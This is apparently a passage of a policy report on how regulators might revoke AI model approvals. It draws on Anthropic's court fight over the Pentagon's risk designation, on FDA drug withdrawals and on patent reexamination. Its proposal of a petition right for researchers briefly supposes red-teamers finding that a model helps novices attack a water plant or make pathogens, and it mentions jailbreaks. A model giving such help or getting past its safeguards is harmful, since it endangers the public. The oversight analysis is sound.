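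Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and the memo listed the company's hostile statements in the press among the reasons for the higher risk. The government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, and it could not. The government had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years while giving the company high-level security clearances. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

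Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found almost nothing in the case that warranted it. Section 3252 concerns an adversary that might sabotage a system, and she read it as covering covert acts rather than open disagreement about a contract. The Secretary also had to determine that milder measures would not work. He stated that they would not, but the record contained no discussion of any such measures. The memo was dated one working day after he publicly ordered the designation, which suggested that officials wrote it to support a decision already made.

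#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's majority opinion as finding "ample support" for the view that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by the statute. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority also held that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit, because it was his responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Anthropic therefore lost on its claims of retaliation and denial of due process.

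Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but it lets an agency act first if there is an urgent national security interest. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, describes the ruling as upholding an immediate blacklisting on those grounds. Anthropic (2026) told the court that one determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. According to the court docket, the company had received the Pentagon's answer to its request for reconsideration by 4 June, three months after the designation, whereas Barchi's entire suspension lasted 15 days.

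The different statutes explain part of the conflict between the two rulings. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government argued the designations were separate actions. Lin also reviewed a much wider set of measures, including the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis. But the courts also disagreed about how closely to question an official who claims a security risk is urgent.

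Lin's approach seems better suited to technical claims that outsiders can check. A court can find out whether a company has remote access to its software, though it may have no good way to second-guess a general about a battlefield. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit on a different ground, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

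On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

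### What carries over to approvals

The holder of an approval would start from a stronger legal position than Anthropic did. Nobody has a right to sell to the Pentagon, so Lin had to find a protected interest in the company's reputation and its eligibility to compete. A developer with a licence could rely on the licence itself, as Barchi did. Mark and Scher consider the due process risks of AI licensing negligible, but they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. That advice matters most when an agency seeks to revoke an approval.

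The law on retaliation would apply at least as strongly to a regulator revoking a licence. Courts sometimes give the government more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went far beyond a customer's decision, and a regulator revoking a licence is not acting as a customer. AI companies often criticise the officials who regulate them, so an agency would do well to base its order on test results that would have led it to act against any developer. It could still use a company's published safety findings as evidence, because that would not be punishing the company for publishing them.

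How far courts would defer to a regulator is harder to predict. A civilian safety agency could not claim to be running a war, but it would surely cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling if a model threatened national security. The agency's claim that the risk was urgent would be weaker if it let the model keep running for months. Anthropic made this argument against the Pentagon, which called Claude a danger while requiring the company to supply it for up to six more months. A regulator that gives hospitals extra time because they rely on a model should explain why those users can safely keep it.

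A developer that complains only about being denied a hearing could win its case and still stay suspended until the agency holds one. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before labelling it a Chinese military company. As Lin noted, the court found only procedural errors and left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. She set aside Anthropic's designation because the government had also been wrong on the substance.

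## Avastin and Makena: how a drug approval is withdrawn

Drug law gives the FDA a written power to end an approval because of new evidence, which it lacked in the Menaflex case. Companies rarely force the agency to use this power, but Genentech and Covis did. Genentech's cancer drug Avastin lost its approval for breast cancer in 2011, and Covis's Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, lost its approval altogether in 2023. The FDA had allowed both uses on early evidence, but later trials had disappointing results.

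### Grounds for withdrawal

Section 355(e) of Title 21 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates most of this work to the FDA, to withdraw a drug's approval if experience or testing shows that it is unsafe. The Secretary must also withdraw approval if new evidence, weighed together with the old, leaves the drug's safety unproven or means there isn't "substantial evidence" that it works, or if the application contained a false statement of a material fact. The company must first get notice and a chance for a hearing, and it can normally keep selling the drug until the FDA issues a final order.

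The FDA therefore has to show only that the evidence no longer meets the standard for approval, not that the drug is harmful or useless. Drug companies have invested on these terms since 1962, although the court in the Petrocoal case doubted that many firms would.

The Secretary can also suspend an approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", under a clause reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938). The company gets a hearing afterwards, which the FDA must expedite under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. Secretaries have hardly ever used this power. In the best-known case, in July 1977, Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He allowed about 90 days for doctors to move patients to other treatments, and a federal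 trial court let the order stand. His delay is easier to defend than the six months the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude, because stopping the drug overnight could have harmed the patients he was trying to protect.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases, and Congress wrote it into law in 1997. A company can win this approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour growth that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. An intermediate clinical endpoint, such as the length of a pregnancy, can also be used. The company must generally also run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer, feel better or function better.

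Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of the FDA, described this arrangement to Silverman (2011) as a contract in which the company can sell a drug sooner in exchange for providing proof later. He argued that nobody could enforce the contract if the FDA could never reverse such an approval.

When a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure. Under the rules that applied to Makena, the company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence. A panel of outside experts attended the hearing and gave advice before the agency's leaders decided. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, pointed out that the FDA "may" withdraw approval after a failed trial, whereas section 355(e) uses "shall". The agency still has to judge whether patients would be better off without the drug.

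### Avastin: a smaller benefit than expected

Avastin was already on the market for other cancers when Genentech sought approval for breast cancer that had spread. The application relied on a trial called E2100. Researchers randomly assigned women to receive the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel alone or with Avastin, and doctors and patients knew which treatment each woman received. The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

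Avastin added 5.5 months to the median time before the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.48, meaning that at any given time, progression occurred at about half the rate in the Avastin group. But the women who took Avastin did not live significantly longer. In December 2007, an expert panel voted 5 to 4 against approval. The FDA approved the use anyway on 22 February 2008, largely because Avastin delayed progression for so long, and required Genentech to submit results from two trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON1.

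Those trials combined Avastin with other chemotherapy drugs. Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, compared the results:

| Trial | Chemotherapy given with Avastin | Added median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 |
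| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 |
| RIBBON1, first group | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 |
| RIBBON1, second group | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, so the dispute was about how much benefit was enough. Pazdur wrote that the approval had depended on the new trials showing either a delay similar to the one in E2100 or longer survival, and they showed neither. Avastin also had serious side effects, including bleeding, strokes and heart attacks, and 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials died from causes related to the drug.

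Pazdur suspected that E2100's results overestimated the benefit. The researchers had stopped the trial after recording 65% of the planned events, and when a trial is stopped early because of good results, the effect may have been measured at a "random high".

Genentech thought Avastin might work especially well with paclitaxel. The company asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial, which would not have finished before 2016, according to the Associated Press (2011). The FDA found no laboratory or clinical evidence of a special interaction between the two drugs.

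#### The patients' objections

At the hearing in June 2011, patients and their families pleaded with the agency to keep the approval. Crystal Hanna, a 35-year-old mother of two, was certain she would have died without Avastin. "We're not just statistics," she told Salahi (2011), in *Avastin Pits Breast Cancer Patients Against FDA Experts*. When the panel voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, audience members shouted at the panelists. A patient advocate called the hearing a "kangaroo court"; the same panel had voted 12 to 1 against the drug a year earlier. Carpenter saw some value in new members but thought replacing the panel midway would have set a disturbing precedent.

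Pazdur had already answered testimony of this kind in his memo. Because the patients took Avastin alongside chemotherapy, he argued, nobody could tell from one woman's recovery which drug had helped her. Some women might well benefit, but the trials gave no way to identify them in advance. His answer is scientifically sound, but it does not address the patients' other complaint, that the decision to take the risk should have been theirs. Patients also disagreed among themselves, and Carpenter noted that the major breast cancer organisations supported withdrawal.

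Commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked Avastin's breast cancer approval on 18 November 2011. Doctors could still prescribe the drug for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other cancers. But a year's treatment could cost $100,000, so patients' access depended largely on whether insurers covered it. The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision* reported that Medicare had no immediate plans to change its coverage. Two large insurers planned to keep paying, while Blue Shield of California planned to stop.

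### Makena: no benefit in the larger trial

Pregnant women who had previously given birth too early received weekly injections of Makena, a synthetic hormone. The evidence for it came from a trial of 463 women at 19 American university hospitals. Of the women on Makena, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The trial stopped recruiting early because the interim results were good.

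The 55% figure was suspiciously high. When the researchers planned the trial, they had expected about 37% of untreated women to deliver early, which was the rate they later found among women taking the drug.

The trial was also not designed to test whether Makena made babies healthier. In 2006, an FDA panel voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate substitute for measuring babies' health. The agency changed its mind after new research showed that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks faced more risks than full-term babies. It granted accelerated approval on 3 February 2011, on condition that the company complete a second trial, PROLONG.

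FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) give the results of PROLONG, which enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries between 2009 and 2018. In the Makena group, 5.4% of the babies died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group. Among women given Makena, 11% gave birth before 35 weeks and 23% before 37 weeks, compared with 12% and 22% of women given the placebo. Makena made no detectable difference to any of these outcomes, including the one on which FDA had based its approval.

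The approval had made PROLONG harder to run. Once American women could get Makena from their doctors, few wanted to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and 61% of the participants came from Russia and Ukraine. Covis then argued that the trial had failed because it had enrolled too many women at low risk, and proposed keeping Makena on sale for a high-risk group while the company ran another trial.

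Covis based its case for that group on an analysis of just 87 women in PROLONG, and the company itself described the analysis as a source of hypotheses. FDA statisticians found no benefit among Black women, American women or other groups that the researchers had specified in advance.

#### The Makena hearing

Preterm birth is especially common among Black women in the United States, which shaped much of the October 2022 hearing. A speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that results from US women of colour should count for more than results from white women in Europe. Covis warned that patients would turn to versions of the drug mixed by pharmacies under looser manufacturing rules.

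The panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new trial. One member, Dr Ellenberg, said that "nobody needs a drug that doesn't work" and that the two trials together left scientists back where they had started. Dr Eisenberg abstained on whether the drug had been shown to work, because nobody had shown that it was ineffective.

Her point was correct, but the law did not require the FDA to show that Makena didn't work. The agency's drug centre agreed with Covis that PROLONG did not "invalidate" the first trial, but argued that one positive trial followed by a larger negative one no longer amounted to substantial evidence. It also argued that a drug with known risks, such as blood clots, needed some benefit to justify them.

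FDA Commissioner Robert Califf and the agency's chief scientist withdrew Makena's approval on 6 April 2023. They refused the company's request to delay the effective date, BioPharma Dive reported. The same decision withdrew eight generic versions that had relied on Makena's approval, according to an FDA notice (2023). Pharmacies and clinics already had some stock. In its announcement, the FDA advised patients with questions to talk to their healthcare providers.

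### Where the time went

The dates that the FDA (2012) published for Avastin and the ones in Witten's report show how much longer Makena took:

| Stage | Avastin | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to confirmatory results | 21 months | 97 months |
| Results to the FDA's proposal to withdraw | 13 months | 19 months |
| Proposal to hearing | 6 months | 24 months |
| Hearing to decision | 5 months | 6 months |
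| Total | 45 months | 146 months |

The FDA spent most of the twelve years that Makena was approved waiting for PROLONG, but it was also slow afterwards. In October 2019, a panel voted 13 to 3 that the evidence for Makena was no longer sufficient, and the drug centre took another 11 months to propose withdrawal. Within nine days, the company asked for a hearing, which the FDA took ten months to grant. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, had stepped aside because of her earlier work on the case, and another official had to take her place. Witten then spent about a year preparing for the three-day hearing by settling disputes over documents, choosing panel members and agreeing on the questions.

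The rules gave the company deadlines of 15 and 30 days but set no comparable deadlines for the FDA. Doctors reacted sooner than the agency did. By Covis's own account, use of Makena fell by 45% after the PROLONG results came out.

### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022, too late to affect the Makena case. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. By the date of approval, the agency must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is now illegal.

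Requiring an early start alone would not have fixed Makena's problem, because PROLONG began in 2009, more than a year before the approval, and still took nine years. An enrolment target would have been more useful if it had covered the whole trial. American participants made up only 23% of the final total, and most of them had already joined by the time of the approval.

The reform also replaced the trial-like hearing with a simpler process. The company receives an explanation of the proposed withdrawal, can meet with the commissioner or a delegate, and can appeal in writing. The public can comment, and the company can ask for an expert panel if none has already considered the matter.

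The FDA used this process for Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal* noted that the decision went to Peter Marks, the head of the agency's biologics centre. He ordered the withdrawal in February 2024, about seven months after the drug centre proposed it, compared with 30 months for Makena. Pepaxto was an easier case because its maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021.

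### Faster action in 2025

In 2025 the FDA suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya, a painful disease that mosquitoes spread. The agency had given it accelerated approval in 2023. Vaccines come under a separate licensing law, which lets the FDA suspend a licence over a danger to health without asking the Secretary to declare an imminent hazard.

On 9 May the FDA recommended pausing Ixchiq for people aged 60 and over while it investigated reports of serious illness, and on 6 August it lifted the pause, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*. Sixteen days later, the FDA (2025) suspended the licence for everyone. It cited four new reports of severe illness, all from outside the United States, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *As Chikungunya Spreads Worldwide, FDA Halts Use of U.S.-Approved Vaccine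 Ixchiq* (2025).

The four reports behind the suspension added to a longer record. AABB's *FDA Suspends BLA for Chikungunya Vaccine* (2025) puts the total at more than 20 serious cases, including a death from brain inflammation that the FDA attributed directly to the vaccine. The maker, Valneva, also had not yet confirmed Ixchiq's benefit in further studies. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) says the FDA has used its withdrawal powers more often and more quickly in recent years, and asks whether legal challenges will follow.

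The FDA used pressure alone against Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. In July 2025, after patients died of liver failure, it publicly asked the maker, Sarepta, to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. Within another week, the agency allowed Sarepta to resume shipments for patients who could still walk.

### Why most companies give in

Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market, Fortune (2023) reported. In earlier cases, the makers had pulled their drugs once the agency made clear that it intended to order removal. (Avastin lost only one of its uses.)

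The FDA's rules encourage companies to accept withdrawal without a hearing. The agency can ask a company to give up its right to one, and if the company agrees, the FDA makes no formal finding against the drug. A company that expects patients to sue has good reason to avoid such a finding. It probably also has other products under review at the FDA, and it may see little point in a public fight over a drug that doctors are already abandoning.

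A company has more reason to resist withdrawal when its drug earns a lot of money, because sales continue while the case goes on. Roche stood to lose up to $1 billion in revenue from Avastin's breast cancer use. An agency that wants companies to withdraw products voluntarily therefore needs a formal procedure quick enough to be a credible threat.

### Does conditional approval weaken the FDA's resolve?

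By the time a confirmatory trial fails, a drug may have devoted patients and a place in treatment guidelines. In 2010 the FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine, a drug for low blood pressure whose benefit nobody had confirmed, but backed down after patients and doctors protested. In 2005 it had compromised over Iressa, limiting the lung cancer drug mainly to patients who were already benefiting. Covis cited both cases in arguing that Makena should stay on the market.

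The condition can also help officials defend a withdrawal. According to Drug Topics, John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's new drugs office, said during the Avastin dispute that the agency had always understood the approval to be open to accelerated withdrawal if the benefit was not confirmed. This understanding made it harder for Genentech to claim that the FDA had changed the rules. The In Vivo Blog (2011) expected the experience to affect future approvals instead, since officials who had been through such a hearing might prefer to wait several years for better data.

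These few cases suggest that the FDA is more likely to withdraw an approval late than to abandon the attempt. But the delay meant that women kept receiving Makena for four years after PROLONG had found no benefit.

### Applying drug rules to AI models

The burden of proof is the part of drug law that would transfer most easily to AI. Suppose a regulator approved a model because a study found that it gave novices no useful help with making a pathogen, and a larger study later found that it did. Under a rule like the FDA's, the regulator could revoke the approval without proving that the first study was flawed or that anyone was about to make a pathogen.

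Designing a confirmatory trial would be much harder for an AI model than for a drug. Researchers could test whether slower tumour growth meant longer life because thousands of women joined the Avastin trials and many of them died. Nobody has established how well a model's refusal rate or its score on a test of dangerous knowledge predicts real harm, and the worst harms are too rare to count. A controlled study can measure whether a model helps people with part of a dangerous task, but the result is only a surrogate for real harm. Carpenter (2024) adds that AI risks may spread from one place to another and that several companies may share responsibility for a single system, which would make it even harder to trace harm to one approved product.

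A regulator could still set a follow-up test in advance, along with its date and the minimum result needed to keep the approval. That minimum needs to be a number. Genentech's trials of Avastin found statistically significant benefits, but the company lost the approval after a long argument about how large the benefit had to be.

Users' objections would also carry less weight in some AI cases. Women who wanted to keep taking Avastin were accepting a risk to themselves, whereas someone who wants to keep using a model that can help make weapons would be putting other people at risk. But it would be harder to remove a single use from a general-purpose model than from a drug. Doctors and insurers control access to a drug, while the model will attempt whatever its users ask unless the developer's safeguards stop it.

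Speed also matters more for AI. Even the Avastin case took 11 months from proposal to decision, and a developer might replace a model in less time. The treatment of Makena's generics suggests a partial solution. Their approvals relied on Makena's and ended with it. Under a similar rule in an AI law, if a model lost its approval, so would any later model that a regulator had cleared based on the earlier model's tests.

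## Patent reexamination: letting outsiders reopen a granted right

In the Avastin and Makena cases, the FDA decided when to propose withdrawal, but patent law lets outsiders start the process. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention, generally until 20 years after the application date. Before granting one, an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) checks that the invention is new and not obvious in light of the prior art, meaning what was already public. Examiners spend an average of 20 hours on each application and often miss earlier work, according to Google's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The FDA spent about as long on an equivalence review of a device like Menaflex. The USPTO may cancel a patent years later, after its owner has raised money and built a business on it.

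However, a patent is not permission to sell anything. Cancelling one generally lets other companies use the invention, whereas revoking an AI model's approval takes the model away from its users.

### Two ways to challenge a patent

Congress created ex parte reexamination in 1980. Anyone can send the patent office earlier patents or printed publications and explain why they cast doubt on a patent, and a lawyer can file the request without naming the client. The office has three months to decide whether the material raises a substantial new question. If it does, an examiner reopens the patent and deals almost entirely with the owner, who may narrow the patent's claims (the numbered statements that define what it covers) to save them.

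Inter partes review, which Congress created in 2011, is more like a trial. The challenger files a petition and must name everyone with a real interest in it. The patent owner has three months to respond, and the office then has three more to decide whether to open, or "institute", a review. If a review opens, judges from the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the USPTO, take evidence from both sides and hold a hearing if either side asks for one.

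| | Ex parte reexamination | Inter partes review |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone, including the owner; the USPTO's director may also start one | Anyone except the owner or a party that has already sued to invalidate the patent |
| When | Any time while the patent is enforceable | From nine months after the grant, but within a year of being sued for infringement |
| Evidence | Earlier patents and printed publications | The same |
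| Threshold | A substantial new question of patentability | A reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim |
| Deadline for the final decision | None, though the law requires "special dispatch" | One year after the review opens, or 18 months for good cause |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not |
| Who may appeal to the courts | The owner | Either side, if it has a concrete stake |

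A challenger in court needs clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the USPTO applies in reexamination. The same earlier publication might therefore defeat a patent at the USPTO but not before a jury.

The need for a concrete stake can stop a public-interest group from appealing. In 2014 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, dismissed an appeal by Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit that had challenged a patent on human embryonic stem cells under an earlier procedure. The law allowed the group to challenge the patent at the patent office, but it had suffered no injury that a federal court could remedy.

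### How often challenges succeed

Challengers filed 1,433 petitions in the year to September 2025, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025). About 5% of these were for post-grant review, a related procedure for new patents. In decisions that year, the board found 22% of all challenged claims unpatentable, and 47% of the claims it had agreed to review. Over the following six months, those shares were 19% and 49%, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). The owner lost at least one claim in 195 of the 244 petitions that reached a final decision in those six months.

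These figures suggest that outsiders with a strong motive can help an office find many of its own mistakes. They don't show that most patents are bad, because challengers pick patents that are both valuable and vulnerable, and the office rejects many petitions before the board considers them in full.

### Three rulings on the power to cancel

Oil States, an oilfield services company, sued a competitor for infringing its patent on equipment that protects wellheads during fracking. The competitor asked for inter partes review, and the board ruled against the patent even though a federal trial court had already interpreted it in the company's favour. Oil States argued that a patent is private property and that only a court can take it away.

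The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two in *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018). Justice Thomas described a patent as a "public franchise" that exists only because Congress created it, and inter partes review as the office's second look at its own grant. Congress had made every patent subject to the possibility of such a review. Justice Gorsuch objected in dissent that political appointees could now influence decisions that had historically belonged to independent judges. Thomas kept the ruling narrow, saying that patents might still be property for due process and compensation purposes.

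An AI approval is even more clearly a public franchise than a patent is. If Congress lets an agency revoke approvals after its own hearing, a developer will struggle to argue that only a court may do so.

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned who makes the final decision. Three of the board's more than 200 judges had invalidated Arthrex's patent on a surgical device. The Secretary of Commerce appoints these judges, and nobody else in the executive branch could overrule them. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that officials with that much power had to be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, or be supervised by someone who was. It fixed this by letting the USPTO's director review the board's decisions. An expert panel that revoked AI approvals would need similar supervision, so Congress could not easily insulate it from politics.

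In *Celgene v. Peter* (2019), Celgene argued that cancelling its patents through inter partes review took its property without payment, because it had obtained them before that procedure existed. The patents covered a system for keeping dangerous drugs such as thalidomide away from pregnant patients. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the patent office had been able to reexamine patents since 1980, on the same kinds of evidence and with the same standard of proof. The court did not decide whether cancelling a patent could ever require compensation. AI developers would have a weaker claim to compensation if the first approvals already came with a procedure for reopening them, even if Congress later replaced it with a faster one.

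### The turn towards protecting owners

Since 2025 the USPTO has refused many petitions without deciding whether the challenger was likely to win. In a March 2025 memo, it listed "settled expectations", the confidence that owners gain as a patent ages, among the factors it would consider. Acting Director Coke Morgan Stewart first refused petitions on this ground in June, in a dispute between two medical device companies, iRhythm and Welch Allyn. She rejected five petitions from iRhythm even though many of the usual factors favoured review (Morgan Lewis, *Meet the New Discretionary Denial Factor on the PTAB Block*, 2025).

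Stewart reasoned that iRhythm had known about Welch Allyn's patent applications and had not sought an early review. IPWatchdog's *iRhythm Creates a New Basis for Discretionary Denial* (2025) reports that iRhythm claimed settled expectations of its own, because it had sold its product for 12 years without complaint from Welch Allyn. Stewart found Welch Allyn's argument more compelling.

Later decisions treated expectations as settled after about six years, apparently by analogy with the six-year limit on damages for infringement. According to Google, an owner need only cite the patent's age, and the challenger must then explain why the office should review it anyway. A change in the law after the grant might be a good enough reason. This presumption protects owners more than the general law on reliance, under which an agency considers how people actually relied on its decision.

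#### Arguments for and against

The patent office wants to encourage early challenges, according to IPWatchdog's *Stewart Denies iRhythm’s Bid to Review Decision Scrapping IPRs* (2025). IPWatchdog's opinion article *Google’s Challenge to PTAB Limits Puts Reliance and Balance on the Line* (2026) argues that investors need to know a patent will last, and that anyone who thinks an old patent is invalid can still prove it in court. A company that has built a factory over ten years does have more to lose than one that received its patent last month.

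Critics answer that a challenger often has no reason to study a patent until its owner sues. Kathi Vidal, who ran the USPTO under President Biden, made a similar point to MLex. Thomas Krause, the office's former solicitor, called the iRhythm decision "pure insanity". Google argues that Congress considered timing and chose a deadline that runs from the lawsuit rather than the grant. It also cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that patents held by firms whose main business is litigation were on average nearly 14 years old. A rule based on age therefore protects some owners who have not built anything.

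The critics have the better argument about reliance. If the office wants to protect investment, it could ask owners to show that they have invested.

#### The effect on petitions

The US patent office opened reviews on 68% of the petitions it decided in the year to September 2024 and 50% the year after. The rate fell to 38% in the nine months to June 2026, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). In those nine months, the director considered 681 petitions at the discretionary stage and refused 407. The patent's age was only one of several possible reasons for refusal. Of the petitions that passed or skipped this stage, 75% led to a review, so weaker petitions probably don't explain the fall.

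Challengers filed only 395 petitions in the same nine months. Many seem to have turned to the older procedure, ex parte reexamination. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026) found that requests for reexamination outnumbered new petitions to the board for the second quarter in a row. The office has less room to refuse these requests, because the law generally requires it to reexamine a patent once it finds a substantial new question.

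#### The challenge in the courts

Google asked the patent office to review a patent that the software company VirtaMove had accused it of infringing. The office refused in July 2025 because the patent had been in force for more than 14 years. By law, a decision on whether to open a review is "final and nonappealable". The Federal Circuit turned Google down in January 2026, having already rejected two similar challenges. Wallach (2026) found in *In re Google LLC* that *Celgene* did not help Google, because that case concerned patents the board had cancelled.

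VirtaMove's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) denied that the office had created a six-year time limit. It calculated that the office had used its discretion against 80.4% of Google's petitions on patents more than six years old, compared with 76.6% of all Google's petitions. That comparison is weak because the second figure includes the petitions on older patents. EconoTimes' *Supreme Court Declines Google Appeal Over VirtaMove Patent Review* (2026) reported that the government also told the justices there was "no bright-line rule".

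The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Google LLC, Petitioner v. VirtaMove, Corp., et al* (2026) on 19 October 2026, according to the case's docket. Kahoot, a maker of quiz software, had filed a similar petition in July, according to McDermott's *‘Settled Expectations’ Challenges Heat Up at SCOTUS as Doctrine’s Author Exits USPTO* (2026). On 7 December the Court also declined to hear Intel and Google's challenge to an earlier policy on refusing reviews, although Justices Sotomayor and Kavanaugh would have heard it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Intel, Google challenge* (2026).

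The USPTO can therefore keep using settled expectations, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether the practice is lawful. The Federal Circuit did not rule out a suit in a trial court arguing that the office should have invited public comment before adopting the practice.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Whether an invention was new depends on facts fixed when the inventor applied. If someone published the same idea a year earlier, the patent was invalid from the start, even if nobody finds the publication for a decade. An AI model, by contrast, can become more dangerous after its approval.

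Patent review therefore corrects mistakes made in granting the patent. In the earlier example of an approved model that turned out to help novices make a nerve agent, the original tests may have been reasonable. Under a petition procedure copied from patent law, reviewers would decide whether the agency had been wrong in March 2027, when they should decide whether the model meets the safety standard now.

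Time on the market is also more relevant to an AI model's approval than to a patent, because it is not evidence of whether an invention was new when it was patented. Six months of heavy use without a serious accident are some evidence that a model is safe, though little evidence about the risk of rare disasters or new jailbreaks. An AI regulator could reasonably give a good record some weight, but it would be a mistake to refuse new evidence because an approval was old.

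Patent review would also be too slow for AI models. A challenger typically waits about 18 months after filing for a decision, and the patent office does not formally cancel the claims until any appeal is over.

### A petition right for outside researchers

Suppose a university team finds that an approved model will help a novice attack a water plant's control system. The team could send the agency the model's version number, the exact prompts, the model's answers and the number of attempts the team needed. The agency's testers could repeat the work within days. If they got similar results, the agency would open a review, show the developer the evidence and set a date for a decision.

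Patent law offers two useful thresholds for such a petition. The agency could ask petitioners to show a reasonable likelihood that the model fails its approval standard, which would screen out vague complaints without expecting researchers to prove the whole case before the agency has looked at it. Requiring a substantial new question would suit models that change often, since the agency could reject a petition that only repeated a jailbreak the developer had already fixed.

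An AI regulator should have to open a review when a petition meets the threshold. The law on inter partes review bars the USPTO from opening a review in some cases but never requires it to open one, which allowed a new director to close off much of the procedure without a change in the law. An AI statute could use the word "shall", set a short deadline for the regulator's answer and require written reasons for a refusal. It could also let courts review refusals, although researchers without a concrete stake might lack standing to appeal, as Consumer Watchdog did.

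Petitions about AI models need different rules on secrecy and access from those in patent law. Patent challengers rely on documents that are already public, but publishing a petition about the water plant could help an attacker, so the agency would have to keep the prompts sealed. Researchers also need permission to test a model. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and a petition right would be of little use to the team if exercising it could get their accounts closed.

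### How competitors could misuse petitions

Competitors file many patent challenges, and nobody expects them to be disinterested. A rival AI developer may be especially good at finding a model's faults because it has the staff, computing power and experience of similar faults in its own products. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed a report from a company that was both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic. But a rival could also time a petition for launch week, or file repeatedly to keep customers nervous.

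Investors could also profit from challenging patents. The challenger in the *Celgene* case was a group backed by Kyle Bass, a hedge fund manager whose strategy included betting against drug companies' shares. Celgene asked the board to punish the group for abusing the process. The board refused because the profit motive is common in patent disputes, and it later found Celgene's patent claims obvious.

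OpenSky behaved worse. In 2021 a jury ordered Intel to pay $2.18 billion to a company called VLSI for infringing two of its patents. OpenSky, formed a few weeks later, challenged one of the patents with a petition largely copied from Intel's, then offered to help VLSI defeat the challenge in return for money. Vidal ruled in 2022 that this was an abuse, but she let the case continue, with Intel taking over the lead, because the evidence against the patent looked strong. The board ruled against the patent in 2023.

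An AI regulator could follow her example by punishing the petitioner while still investigating the model. It could also require petitioners to reveal who paid for their research, and reject repeat petitions that contain nothing new. A challenger who loses an inter partes review generally can't later raise arguments it could reasonably have made the first time. That would be a bad rule for safety evidence, since a dangerous capability matters even if the petitioner should have reported it sooner.

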